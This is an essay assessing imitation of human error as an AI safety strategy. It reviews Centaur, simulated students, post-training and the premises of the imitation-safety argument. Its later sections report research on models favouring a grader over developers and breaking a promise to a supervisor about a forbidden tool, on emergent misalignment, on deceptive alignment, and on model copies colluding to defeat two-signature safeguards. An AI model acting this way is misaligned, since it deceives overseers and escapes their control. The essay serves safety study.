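In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text for the four tasks in which Centaur predicts people best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks without the instructions, and on two with only the list of past choices. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialized models did. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical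 cues instead of understanding the task.

The test with the false instruction to always press J is weaker than it looks. Centaur learned to predict participants, and the rest of the text showed that they were plainly not pressing J every time, so a good predictor should expect them to continue as before. Centaur also did best on every task when the text was intact, so it must have used some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

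Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks are too few to refute the whole approach but enough to shift the burden of proof.

In a broader test, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and measured how well eight of the models still predicted people's responses. A score of 1 means a model predicted as well as it did with the full text, and 0 means it did no better than random guessing.

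| What the text contained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for what people saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a list of possible responses | −0.26 |

These models relied mainly on what participants had seen and been told, and past choices alone were not enough. The negative scores probably exaggerate this, because a model that merely lacked information could guess evenly and score 0. It scores below 0 only if it is confidently wrong, perhaps because it never saw text with placeholders during training. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply exactly to Centaur. However, several of them predicted people's behavior in known experiments as well as Centaur did.

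Oh and Gobet also found that training on human choices mattered about ten times as much as model size in known experiments. This training reduced the loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.731 to 0.528, while a 14-billion-parameter model without this training scored 0.647. But in 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 trained models beat the untrained 14-billion-parameter model. Small models can apparently learn the errors people make in particular tasks without learning much about the errors people make in others.

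### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In most of these tests, a model predicts one choice at a time and is then given the person's actual choice. Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds and switches once, after the first machine stops paying. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch. Namazova and colleagues used a similar example to explain why they had Centaur play by itself, sampling each choice at temperature 1 and adding it to the prompt for the next round.

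In the first task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the two rates were swapped. In some runs Centaur never changed machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting single choices, but it adapted better to the swap. The comparison data came from a simple learning formula and not from people, so the result is evidence that Centaur adapts poorly, but it doesn't measure how far Centaur is from human behaviour.

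In a second task, which used human data, participants chose between two machines and knew whether they had one choice left or six. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Centaur, acting alone in this task, scored about as well as people did (an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two studies measured different things, and a model can match people's scores without making choices the way they do.

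The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is the most informative about errors. Participants have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep using the old rule or abandon the new one after finding it. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, made both kinds of mistake much more often than people.

Elsewhere, Centaur makes too few mistakes. Science (2025) reported on tests by critics of the model, University of Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. When prompted to, it also gave superhuman reaction times of one millisecond. Kritik Bakış reprints the report as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025).

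*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that such failures are to be expected, because the basic limits of the human mind do not apply to Centaur. It adds that even if Centaur passed these tests, good predictions would not explain anything about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, agreed in The New York Times that the model does not yet offer a theory of the mind.

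A system can imitate human errors without explaining them, as Maia does, but it still matters that the system lacks the limits that cause those errors in people. People forget long lists of all kinds because their memory is small, while a model with a huge memory has to learn separately, from examples, when to forget. Maia-2 has a similar problem, since it plays like a beginner while still representing threats that a beginner would miss.

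### Simulated students

Teachers in training could practise on a simulated student, and developers could use one to test tutoring software. A useful simulated student has to make believable mistakes and stop making them for believable reasons. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tests the second requirement. The model receives a problem, a wrong answer caused by a particular misconception, and a teacher's feedback. It should correct itself only if the feedback addresses that misconception.

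A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger might improve after hearing how to borrow a ten, but should not suddenly find the right answer after a reminder to line up the columns. A language model imitating this pupil might make the same mistake but then correct it after either hint, unlike the pupil, because it can already subtract and any hint that its answer is wrong is enough for it to solve the problem properly.

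In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) used a program to generate examples of faulty reasoning, checking that each wrong answer was consistent with the misconception behind it. Models trained on these examples got better at giving the wrong answer that a stated misconception would produce, and at working out the misconception from a wrong answer. The trained models also wrote wrong options for multiple-choice tests that were closer to the ones experts write.

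*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on ten misconceptions at once learned to reproduce each of them, while their ability to solve problems correctly stayed stable. This is useful for tutoring, which requires knowing both the misconception and the right answer. It also means that the training adds misconceptions to a competent model rather than making the model confused in the way a pupil is.

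These studies show that models can learn to make the right kind of mistake on request. They show less about how often students make each mistake, because someone has to specify which misconception the simulated student has. A realistic class would also need the right number of students with each misconception, and students who apply one only some of the time. That information has to come from real students, and *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* suggests that several educational institutions would probably have to pool their records to get enough.

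### Text predictors and assistants

Most people who ask a language model to play a student or a voter use an assistant such as ChatGPT. To make an assistant, developers first train a *base model* to predict text, which contains many human errors. They then train it further to be helpful and correct, a stage called *post-training*. On balance, post-training seems to make the model worse at imitating people.

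The best evidence comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Binz, Akata and colleagues. They collected a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and used it to compare base models from three families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison. Its average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 over models trained to reason step by step.

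These effects are small but growing. For instruction-following models in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues found that the assistants' top choices matched people's less often than before post-training. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because giving too much probability to the most common human response would not make the top choices match less often. Post-training must also change which responses the models consider likely.

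The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb and biases, that a base model picks these up from human text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models are highly rational overall, especially the larger ones, and that groups of them are more alike and more cooperative than human groups. If such a model predicts what people will do by working out the sensible choice, it will overestimate how rational they are. In the example of the $1,000, it might predict that most people would gamble.

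A common remedy is to describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues tested this with details such as age, nationality, education and medical diagnoses, which raised or lowered the accuracy of predictions about individuals by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Further training on human choices worked better: Centaur, which was trained on the earlier dataset, was 0.28 standard deviations better on new tasks in Psych-201. So post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like if its aim is to copy people. The result is also some evidence against the claim that Centaur only memorized its training experiments, although it again concerns predicting one choice at a time.

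Surveys show more clearly what assistants get wrong. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 questions about the economy that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. In one test, models answered in their own words as individual respondents, sometimes from a stated political, economic or religious group. Another model then sorted the answers into Pew's four options. In the other test, models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table gives the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

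| Models | Answering as people: base | Answering as people: post-trained | Estimating: base | Estimating: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 26% | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 25% | 37% | 28% | 29% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 27% | 43% | 22% | 19% |

Post-trained models were much worse at answering as people, mainly because their answers were too similar to one another. Raising the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety did not solve the problem. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

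The base models' results were also unimpressive, with an error about the same as the 27% that would come from spreading the answers evenly over the four options. But they clearly beat an even spread on a second measure, which gives credit for answers close to the right one, so they had learned roughly where opinion lies. *SimBench* (2025), a broader set of tests, reports that base models do better on questions that divide people, while models trained to follow instructions do better when most people agree.

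An assistant can therefore estimate how people's answers vary without being able to vary its own answers in the same way. The best estimates in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues came from Claude Opus 4.6, an assistant, with an error of 14%. A designer could ask such a model what percentage of people would choose each answer, then draw answers at random in those proportions. This would make answers to a single multiple-choice question much less uniform, but it wouldn't work for a conversation, and it would ignore how one person's answers to different questions are related.

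### How to validate an error profile

Predicting a person's next choice is not enough to show that a model has learned an error profile. Researchers should measure the model's error rate by letting it act alone through whole sessions at temperature 1. They should also split the human participants in half and measure how much the halves differ, since any two groups of people will differ somewhat by chance. If the model differs from people by no more than that, it matches them as closely as the data can show.

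Researchers need to count each kind of error separately. Suppose 20 pupils in 100 get 52 − 38 wrong, and 15 of them answer 26. A model that also gives 20 wrong answers, but scatters them over many numbers, matches the pupils' error rate but not their specific errors. In open-ended text, someone also has to decide which kind of error each answer contains. Researchers increasingly leave this to another language model, which also makes errors. The model that sorted the survey answers had an agreement score of 0.66 with a human expert, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

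To check whether a model makes errors in the same situations as people, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model's errors change as people's do. They have done this by changing the clock in chess and the teacher's feedback for simulated students. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that when researchers reworded moral scenarios, the models' answers did not consistently follow those of people. Centaur and Llama did better than two older OpenAI models but had the same weakness. Such tests are expensive because every variation requires new human data, but they are the only way to find out whether a model will make human errors in situations that its training data didn't cover.

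Variation between people is the hardest part to check. For example, two classes of 100 pupils might each answer ten subtraction problems that all require borrowing. In the real class, 30 pupils have a misconception about borrowing and get every problem wrong, while the other 70 get everything right. In the simulated class, every pupil has an independent 30% chance of getting each problem wrong. Both classes have a 30% error rate on every problem, but 70 real pupils get full marks, compared with about three simulated ones (0.7^10 = 2.8%). A teacher who practised on the simulated class would see many errors that look careless, but would not encounter the misconception.

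Comparing whole sessions would reveal this difference. Binz and colleagues did this for one learning task, in which some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was rewarded before, and others do a mixture. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same range of strategies. But Oh and Gobet note that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks the same person across experiments. Without such records, nobody can test whether a simulated person who is impulsive in one task is also impulsive in the next, as a real person might be.

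## Whether human-like error limits dangerous optimization

Even a model that reproduced people's error profile perfectly would not automatically be safer than an optimizer. The safety argument also depends on claims about where danger comes from and what a system learns by copying people. It has five premises:

1. Capable systems are dangerous mainly because they search hard for high scores.
2. People rarely take catastrophic actions, so a system that copies people will rarely take them either.
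3. A system trained on people's mistakes learns only those mistakes.
4. A system that copies people doesn't make plans of its own.
5. Behaviour that is harmless in one person is harmless in many fast copies of that person.

### Limits on skill and limits on aims

A system can be safe because it lacks the skill to cause harm or because it isn't trying to. Four hypothetical agents, each in charge of the chemicals at a town's waterworks, illustrate the difference.

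| | Human skill | Superhuman skill |
|---|---|---|
| Good aims | Sometimes misreads a gauge, but an alarm usually goes off in time | Keeps the water cleaner than any person could |
| Bad aims | Tries to poison the water, but alarms and colleagues will probably prevent it | Tries to poison the water and knows how to get past the alarms |

Copying human errors keeps a system in the left-hand column. Whether it ends up in the top or bottom row depends on whom it copies and what else it learns from them.

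A limit on skill makes each attempt at harm less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts, whereas a limit on aims prevents them. If the less skilled poisoner has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 95% (1 − 0.99^300).

Human errors are useful only in an agent with bad aims, because they make some of its harmful attempts fail. Otherwise they just make its work worse. Most of the safety of imitation therefore has to come from copying what decent people try to do, with their errors as a backup in case that fails.

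### Whether the danger comes from chasing scores

Language models are first trained to imitate human text. Many then go through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If searching for high scores is the main source of danger, dangerous tendencies should grow during this second stage.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for one such tendency in OpenAI's o3. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict:

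1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader wants one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did what the grader supposedly wanted.

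The documents need to include a second authority. If they described only the grader's preferences, a model might adopt them simply because it inferred that users wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, using versions without safety training. Most of the tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. Its behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

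They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader wants the task finished | Documents say the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, because its honesty had come to depend on the grader much more than the early version's had.

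These results support the first premise, although none of the versions tested was a pure imitator. The effect may not be general. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models' training differed in many ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

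### How training amplifies rare behaviour

Other researchers have studied why some behaviours spread during reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics, which treats behaviours like competing variants of a gene. If a behaviour's advantage stays constant, the equation takes a simple form:

log-odds after n batches = starting log-odds + n × k × g

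The log-odds of a behaviour with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The advantage g is how many standard deviations the behaviour's average reward is above that of the alternatives, and k is a constant for the training method. The starting value comes from the model after it was trained to imitate example answers. When k was fitted to a single training run, the equation's predictions of how much each component of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual results across 318 runs. The equation also predicted whether training would increase or reduce particular kinds of misbehaviour.

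The equation shows how much an imitator's good habits protect against harmful behaviour once score-based training begins. If k is 0.01 and a harmful behaviour has an advantage of 1, a behaviour that the imitator produces once in a million answers starts with log-odds of −13.8 and reaches a probability of 50% after about 1,380 batches. If the behaviour is a thousand times rarer, at once in a billion answers, this takes about 2,070 batches, which is only 50% longer.

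In practice, rarity helps more than this, because training can't reward a behaviour that never occurs during the run. If a run produces ten million answers, a behaviour that occurs once in a billion answers has about a 1% chance of appearing. If a behaviour has a probability of exactly zero, training can't make it more common through reward.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones.

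Reward-seeking may have a particular advantage because working out what the grader checks can help with almost any task, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which improvement on one task partly carries over to others. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training includes enough different tasks. The model assumes that reward-seeking improves scores on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. It also assumes that getting better at reward-seeking doesn't improve task-specific skills, or the reverse, which its creator calls "probably pretty unrealistic".

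Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal account of these training pressures. The goal is to measure which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. If the toy model is right about the effect of variety, the training that makes a model more broadly capable also tends to move it away from imitation.

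### Imitation and the mildness of language models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless someone makes a technical breakthrough, gives one of the strongest statements of what imitation contributes to safety. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that today's language models are competent largely because of imitation. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) describes two ways an AI could achieve impressive things. It could search for actions that produce the outcomes it wants, which he thinks makes it ruthless by default, or it could copy skilled people. He thinks language models are not ruthless by default because they copy people, who are not ruthless by default either.

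Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to prevent ruthless AI for long. He thinks either language models will remain mostly imitators and never become superintelligent, or developers will find a way to make them search for outcomes, which will also make them ruthless. He expects the first, followed by a different kind of AI that does search.

A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that a model built on imitation might keep human-like goals even as it becomes more capable. Byrnes replied that a system that keeps learning on its own has to decide which new ideas to keep. He argued that it can do this reliably only by judging their results, which would gradually dilute the influence of human text.

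Neither side has decisive evidence. The o3 results show that score-based training can weaken habits learned from people, and the Olmo results suggest that it doesn't always. Both sides agree that imitation has made language models milder than a pure optimizer would be, but not on how much further training the models can undergo and still stay mild.

### How rarely people do terrible things

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue for the second premise in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let everyone die. A system that took control and then allowed human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person. Imitation training pushes a system to be indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain how the training would fail so badly.

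The argument that human-like error limits dangerous optimization is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller disasters. People have started wars, planted bombs and stolen billions. A model trained on a large share of the internet learns from some of these people, so even a perfect imitator would sometimes act like them.

Users can also make such behaviour much more common. Suppose one demonstrator in 10,000 is a fraudster, and a user gives the model the opening of a scam letter to continue. If fraudsters write such an opening in one document out of 100, and everyone else does so in one out of ten million, the probability that a fraudster is the author is:

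(0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.9999 × 0.0000001) = 91%

If the model is imitating correctly, it should now continue the letter as a fraudster would. Most people rarely commit fraud, but that is weak evidence about what the model will do, because the prompt has narrowed the imitation to the few who do.

Cohen and Hutter consider an extreme case, based on a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model starts to treat its own recent actions as part of a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world. They think this is unlikely to happen by accident but accept that someone could arrange it, as with ChaosGPT, a program set up to play a destructive AI. They argue that the model would still be imitating a human author, who could describe a conquest in general terms but couldn't write a plan that would work, because no human knows one.

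In the waterworks example, the system described by this reply belongs in the bottom left-hand corner, with bad aims but only human skill. That is reassuring about harms that would require knowledge nobody has, but much less so about fraud or known weapons, for which human skill is enough.

Designers can reduce this problem by choosing the demonstrators. A model trained only on the decisions of hospital pharmacists has no scam letters in its training data, and only an unusual prompt would make it behave like anyone else. The premise holds best for narrow imitators of carefully chosen people and worst for general models trained on whatever text was available.

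### When bad examples teach more than their errors

A chess model that falls for the tempting push to b6 has learned a mistake that many players make, and nobody has suggested that this makes it worse in any other way. Other bad examples can affect a language model's behavior well beyond the task they show. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained several models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The follow-up paper *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models wrote insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen.

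This is a problem for the first premise as well as the third. The models learned by imitating recorded answers, without any score to maximize, and still became more harmful.

The effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material. If the flaws themselves had caused the bad behaviour, the educational examples should have caused it too. One explanation is that a model learns something about the kind of person who would give such an answer. Someone who secretly gives a user dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, which isn't true of someone who writes it for a lesson on security.

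*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which lets older tendencies return. If that is right, an imitator that never had safety training can't be affected in this way. But if the model is instead inferring the author's character, imitators should be especially vulnerable, because predicting people accurately involves working out what kind of people they are.

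Training a model to cheat for reward has similarly broad effects. Højmark and colleagues took two open models that others had trained to exploit faulty graders and compared them with the original versions. They measured how much more often each model used a certain coding style when, according to the documents, the grader preferred it.

| Model | Difference before training to cheat | Difference after |
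|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The style had nothing to do with cheating, so the training had made these models more responsive to the grader in general. Højmark and colleagues also mention inoculation prompting, a partial remedy from earlier research that uses instructions during training to narrow the gap between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards. This fits the idea that the apparent reason for an action influences what a model learns from it.

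It matters whether an error looks like an honest mistake or misconduct. Most human errors in chess, arithmetic and driving are clearly honest mistakes. A programmer's security flaw may be just as innocent, but a record that contains only the user's request and the faulty code doesn't show this. Labelling each example with the person's skill level might help, because the model could then attribute a beginner's flaws to inexperience. Researchers could test this by training two models on identical flawed code, labelled as a beginner's work for one model and an expert's for the other, and then comparing their behaviour on unrelated tasks.

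### Planning inside an imitator

People make plans, so a good imitator has to predict the results of planning and may need to do some planning itself. The fourth premise is plausible only if it means that an imitator plans only to predict people, and no further than they do.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post, David Krueger argues that even this may be false. A flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the process that produces them, including planning, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance into the future, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a model may then try to gain money, influence or security first, because these help with almost any long-term goal.

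Krueger worries that planning as well as possible may be simpler to describe than planning the way a person does, with shortcuts and lapses. If so, a learning method that favors simple explanations might produce a better planner than the person it was supposed to copy. He is very uncertain how much this problem matters, and notes that small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless and that designers could restrict the model to prevent it from planning.

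Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should also notice that people, even when they are very thorough, don't plan to seize control of the world to make sure that a task succeeds. They add that a model has to fit all its data, and that one that planned like a person in most situations and perfectly in a few would be more complicated than one that always planned like a person.

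This reply is convincing when the data are broad, but less so when they are narrow. Suppose a model learns from a scheduling clerk whose tasks all end within a week. A planner that looks one week ahead and a planner that looks ahead forever would make the same choices in every recorded task, so the data fit both equally well. But the two would behave differently if put in charge of a ten-year project. The records need to include tasks long enough to show how far ahead people plan.

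Leela's chess network seems to have learned to look ahead by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports three kinds of evidence for this:

- When the researchers altered the network's internal activity on the squares of future moves, its choice of move changed unusually strongly.
- Some parts of the network moved information between the squares of earlier and later moves.
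- A simple classifier could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz found that a chess network can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

But Leela's creators trained the network to play strongly, which rewards looking ahead. An imitator needs to look ahead only as far as this helps it predict people's moves. Looking ahead may make predictions of weak players less accurate, as it did when researchers added search to Maia. It does help predict experts, which is why copying them well took some search. Imitators of experts are therefore the most likely to learn to plan.

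A network that can look ahead doesn't always act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied puzzles where the same kind of network seems to find the solution partway through its calculation and then drops it. The paper concludes that habits learned in training can override the look-ahead. So finding planning inside a network does not prove that planning controls its behaviour.

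### Whether an inner planner would have its own goals

An imitator that plans becomes dangerous if it uses its planning for something other than prediction. Cohen and Hutter examine several arguments that this would happen. One comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a system able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system uses the planner's results only to predict what a person would do. For example, it might work out which emails would get a factory built, but the factory won't be built unless something sends them.

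Yudkowsky also argues that the part of a system that decides what to think about might seek power in order to predict better, since good predictions require it to decide well. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. It has to know about the outside world to predict people, but the simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices have no effect there, so it has no reason to try to influence the world.

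The most influential argument is about *deceptive alignment*, in which part of a system has its own goal, imitates people faithfully during training to avoid being modified, and pursues its goal afterwards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. Cohen and Hutter object to applying it to imitators for two reasons. First, that part of the system would have to know that it belongs to a program on a computer, that its answers affect how training changes it, and that training will end. Predicting people doesn't obviously require any of this knowledge. Second, its only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation every time, and, as they put it, "a rock could do that." Training would therefore tend to replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use.

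They admit that the second objection is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The first has also become weaker. Large text collections contain plenty of writing about how developers train language models, so a model can learn this just by predicting text. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. This shows that a model can have such knowledge and act on it, but not that a pure imitator would use it to protect a goal of its own, because these versions had gone through reinforcement learning.

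Cohen's confidence here is compatible with the 2024 work he led on rare actions that a learned model of people fails to rule out. A pure imitator takes such an action only as often as it predicts a person would, which is very rarely, whereas an optimizer that starts from the imitator can seek the action out. His defence therefore covers pure imitators, but most systems in use today have also been trained for high scores.

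### Asking a predictor for better work than people do

Users can also bring non-human planning into an imitator by asking for something people would rarely write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, points out that getting more from a predictive model means giving it a less likely situation to predict from, which adds risk. For example, the model may predict the work of a dangerous AI instead of a person's.

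Suppose a predictor attributes one technical document in 1,000 to a hostile AI and the rest to people. A user then asks for a document so good that only one in 100,000 human documents would match it, but one in 100 of the AI's would. The chance that the AI is the author rises from 0.1% to about 50%. The more impressive the requested document, the more likely the predictor is to imitate the AI, including any tricks the AI might include.

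*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that such requests can still be useful if the model assigns a low probability to a hostile superintelligence already existing. Users can also reduce the risk by asking for work that a good human expert could plausibly produce. Specifying a skill level does this if real people have reached that level. For example, a chess rating of 2500 would work because many people have reached it, whereas only machines have reached 3500.

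### One person and ten thousand copies

A payments clerk who checks 50 invoices a day and makes one serious mistake per 100,000 invoices will make one about every eight years. If a company runs 10,000 copies of that clerk at 20 times human speed, they will check ten million invoices a day and make about 100 serious mistakes. Someone has to find and correct those mistakes, but the error rate per invoice is the same. If the copies do work that 200,000 people would otherwise have done, and make their mistakes independently, scale by itself adds no extra harm.

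Copies of the same person are unlikely to make independent mistakes, though. Suppose a new kind of forged invoice would fool one clerk in 1,000. If a criminal sends it to 200,000 different clerks, about 200 will pay. If the clerks are all copies of one person, and being fooled depends on that person's habits, there is a 0.1% chance that all 200,000 pay; otherwise, none do. The average loss is the same, but the worst case is a thousand times larger. The criminal can also test many forgeries on one copy and send a successful one to all the others.

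*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a related point with a mathematical model in which many copies of an agent follow the same policy under the same conditions. Having more copies doesn't diversify their risk of being discarded. By the same reasoning, people who depend on these agents can't spread their own risk by using more copies of one AI model.

Shared dispositions also make harmful cooperation easier. If a crime needs ten willing people, and each has an independent 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is one in 10^20. For ten copies of one person, it could be as high as 1%, because if one copy agrees, the others might all agree too. Many safeguards, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment, rely on conspirators being hard to recruit. They offer much less protection when the signers are copies of the same model.

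Copies may also change one another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that systems which start out unambitious could develop more coordinated and longer-term bad aims while in use, through shared context and other channels between copies. It discusses systems that try to perform well in ways people can check, not pure imitators, but an imitator's behaviour also depends on its context. In the experiment with the silent teacher, Mixtral began to predict more silence once the transcript contained enough of it. If copies read one another's output, they could similarly begin to imitate strange behaviour in one of them.

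The fifth premise is therefore reasonable for separate, ordinary tasks, but not for tasks in which copies can fail together or cooperate. Designers could make the copies more like a human workforce by training them on different demonstrators, so that they have different weaknesses, and by limiting how many run at once and how fast they act.

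## What imitation costs in usefulness

Limiting the number and speed of copies makes imitators less useful, but limiting each copy to human skill usually reduces their usefulness more. The skill limit mattered little while people were better than machines at most work. We can now measure the loss in medical diagnosis, because researchers have given doctors and an AI system the same cases.

### What a copy of a doctor would miss

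Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its answer. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references got only 22% of the hard cases right.

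Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which the gap was smaller. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

A perfect imitator of these physicians, sampling at temperature 1, would be right exactly as often as they were. The last column shows how many more diagnoses it would miss than the AI system did.

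| Cases | AI system | Physicians | Extra misses per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Very hard, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| More typical emergencies | 80% | 47% | 33 |
| Emergencies in the separate study | 67% | 55% | 12 |

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how an earlier version of the Microsoft test worked:

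1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file supplies the results, and makes up plausible ones for tests that the file doesn't mention.
3. It commits to a single diagnosis.
4. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

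The 21 physicians in that version had a median of 12 years' experience and averaged 19.9%. They were all generalists, they worked alone, and the researchers told them not to look anything up, because the cases are available online. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The journal also chooses its cases for their difficulty. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the test can't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there.

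The figure of 47 extra misses is therefore far too high for ordinary practice, where many patients have something simple or nothing wrong. But the emergency results suggest that imitation would still cause some extra misses in more typical cases. Nobody knows yet how much this would affect patients. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO with physicians on real patients at a Boston hospital.

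### A result that experts had not found

A system that imitates one doctor may miss a diagnosis that another doctor would make. In research, it might miss a result that no person has found. One example concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had sped it up only slightly. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps by the textbook method, and had been just as hard to speed up.

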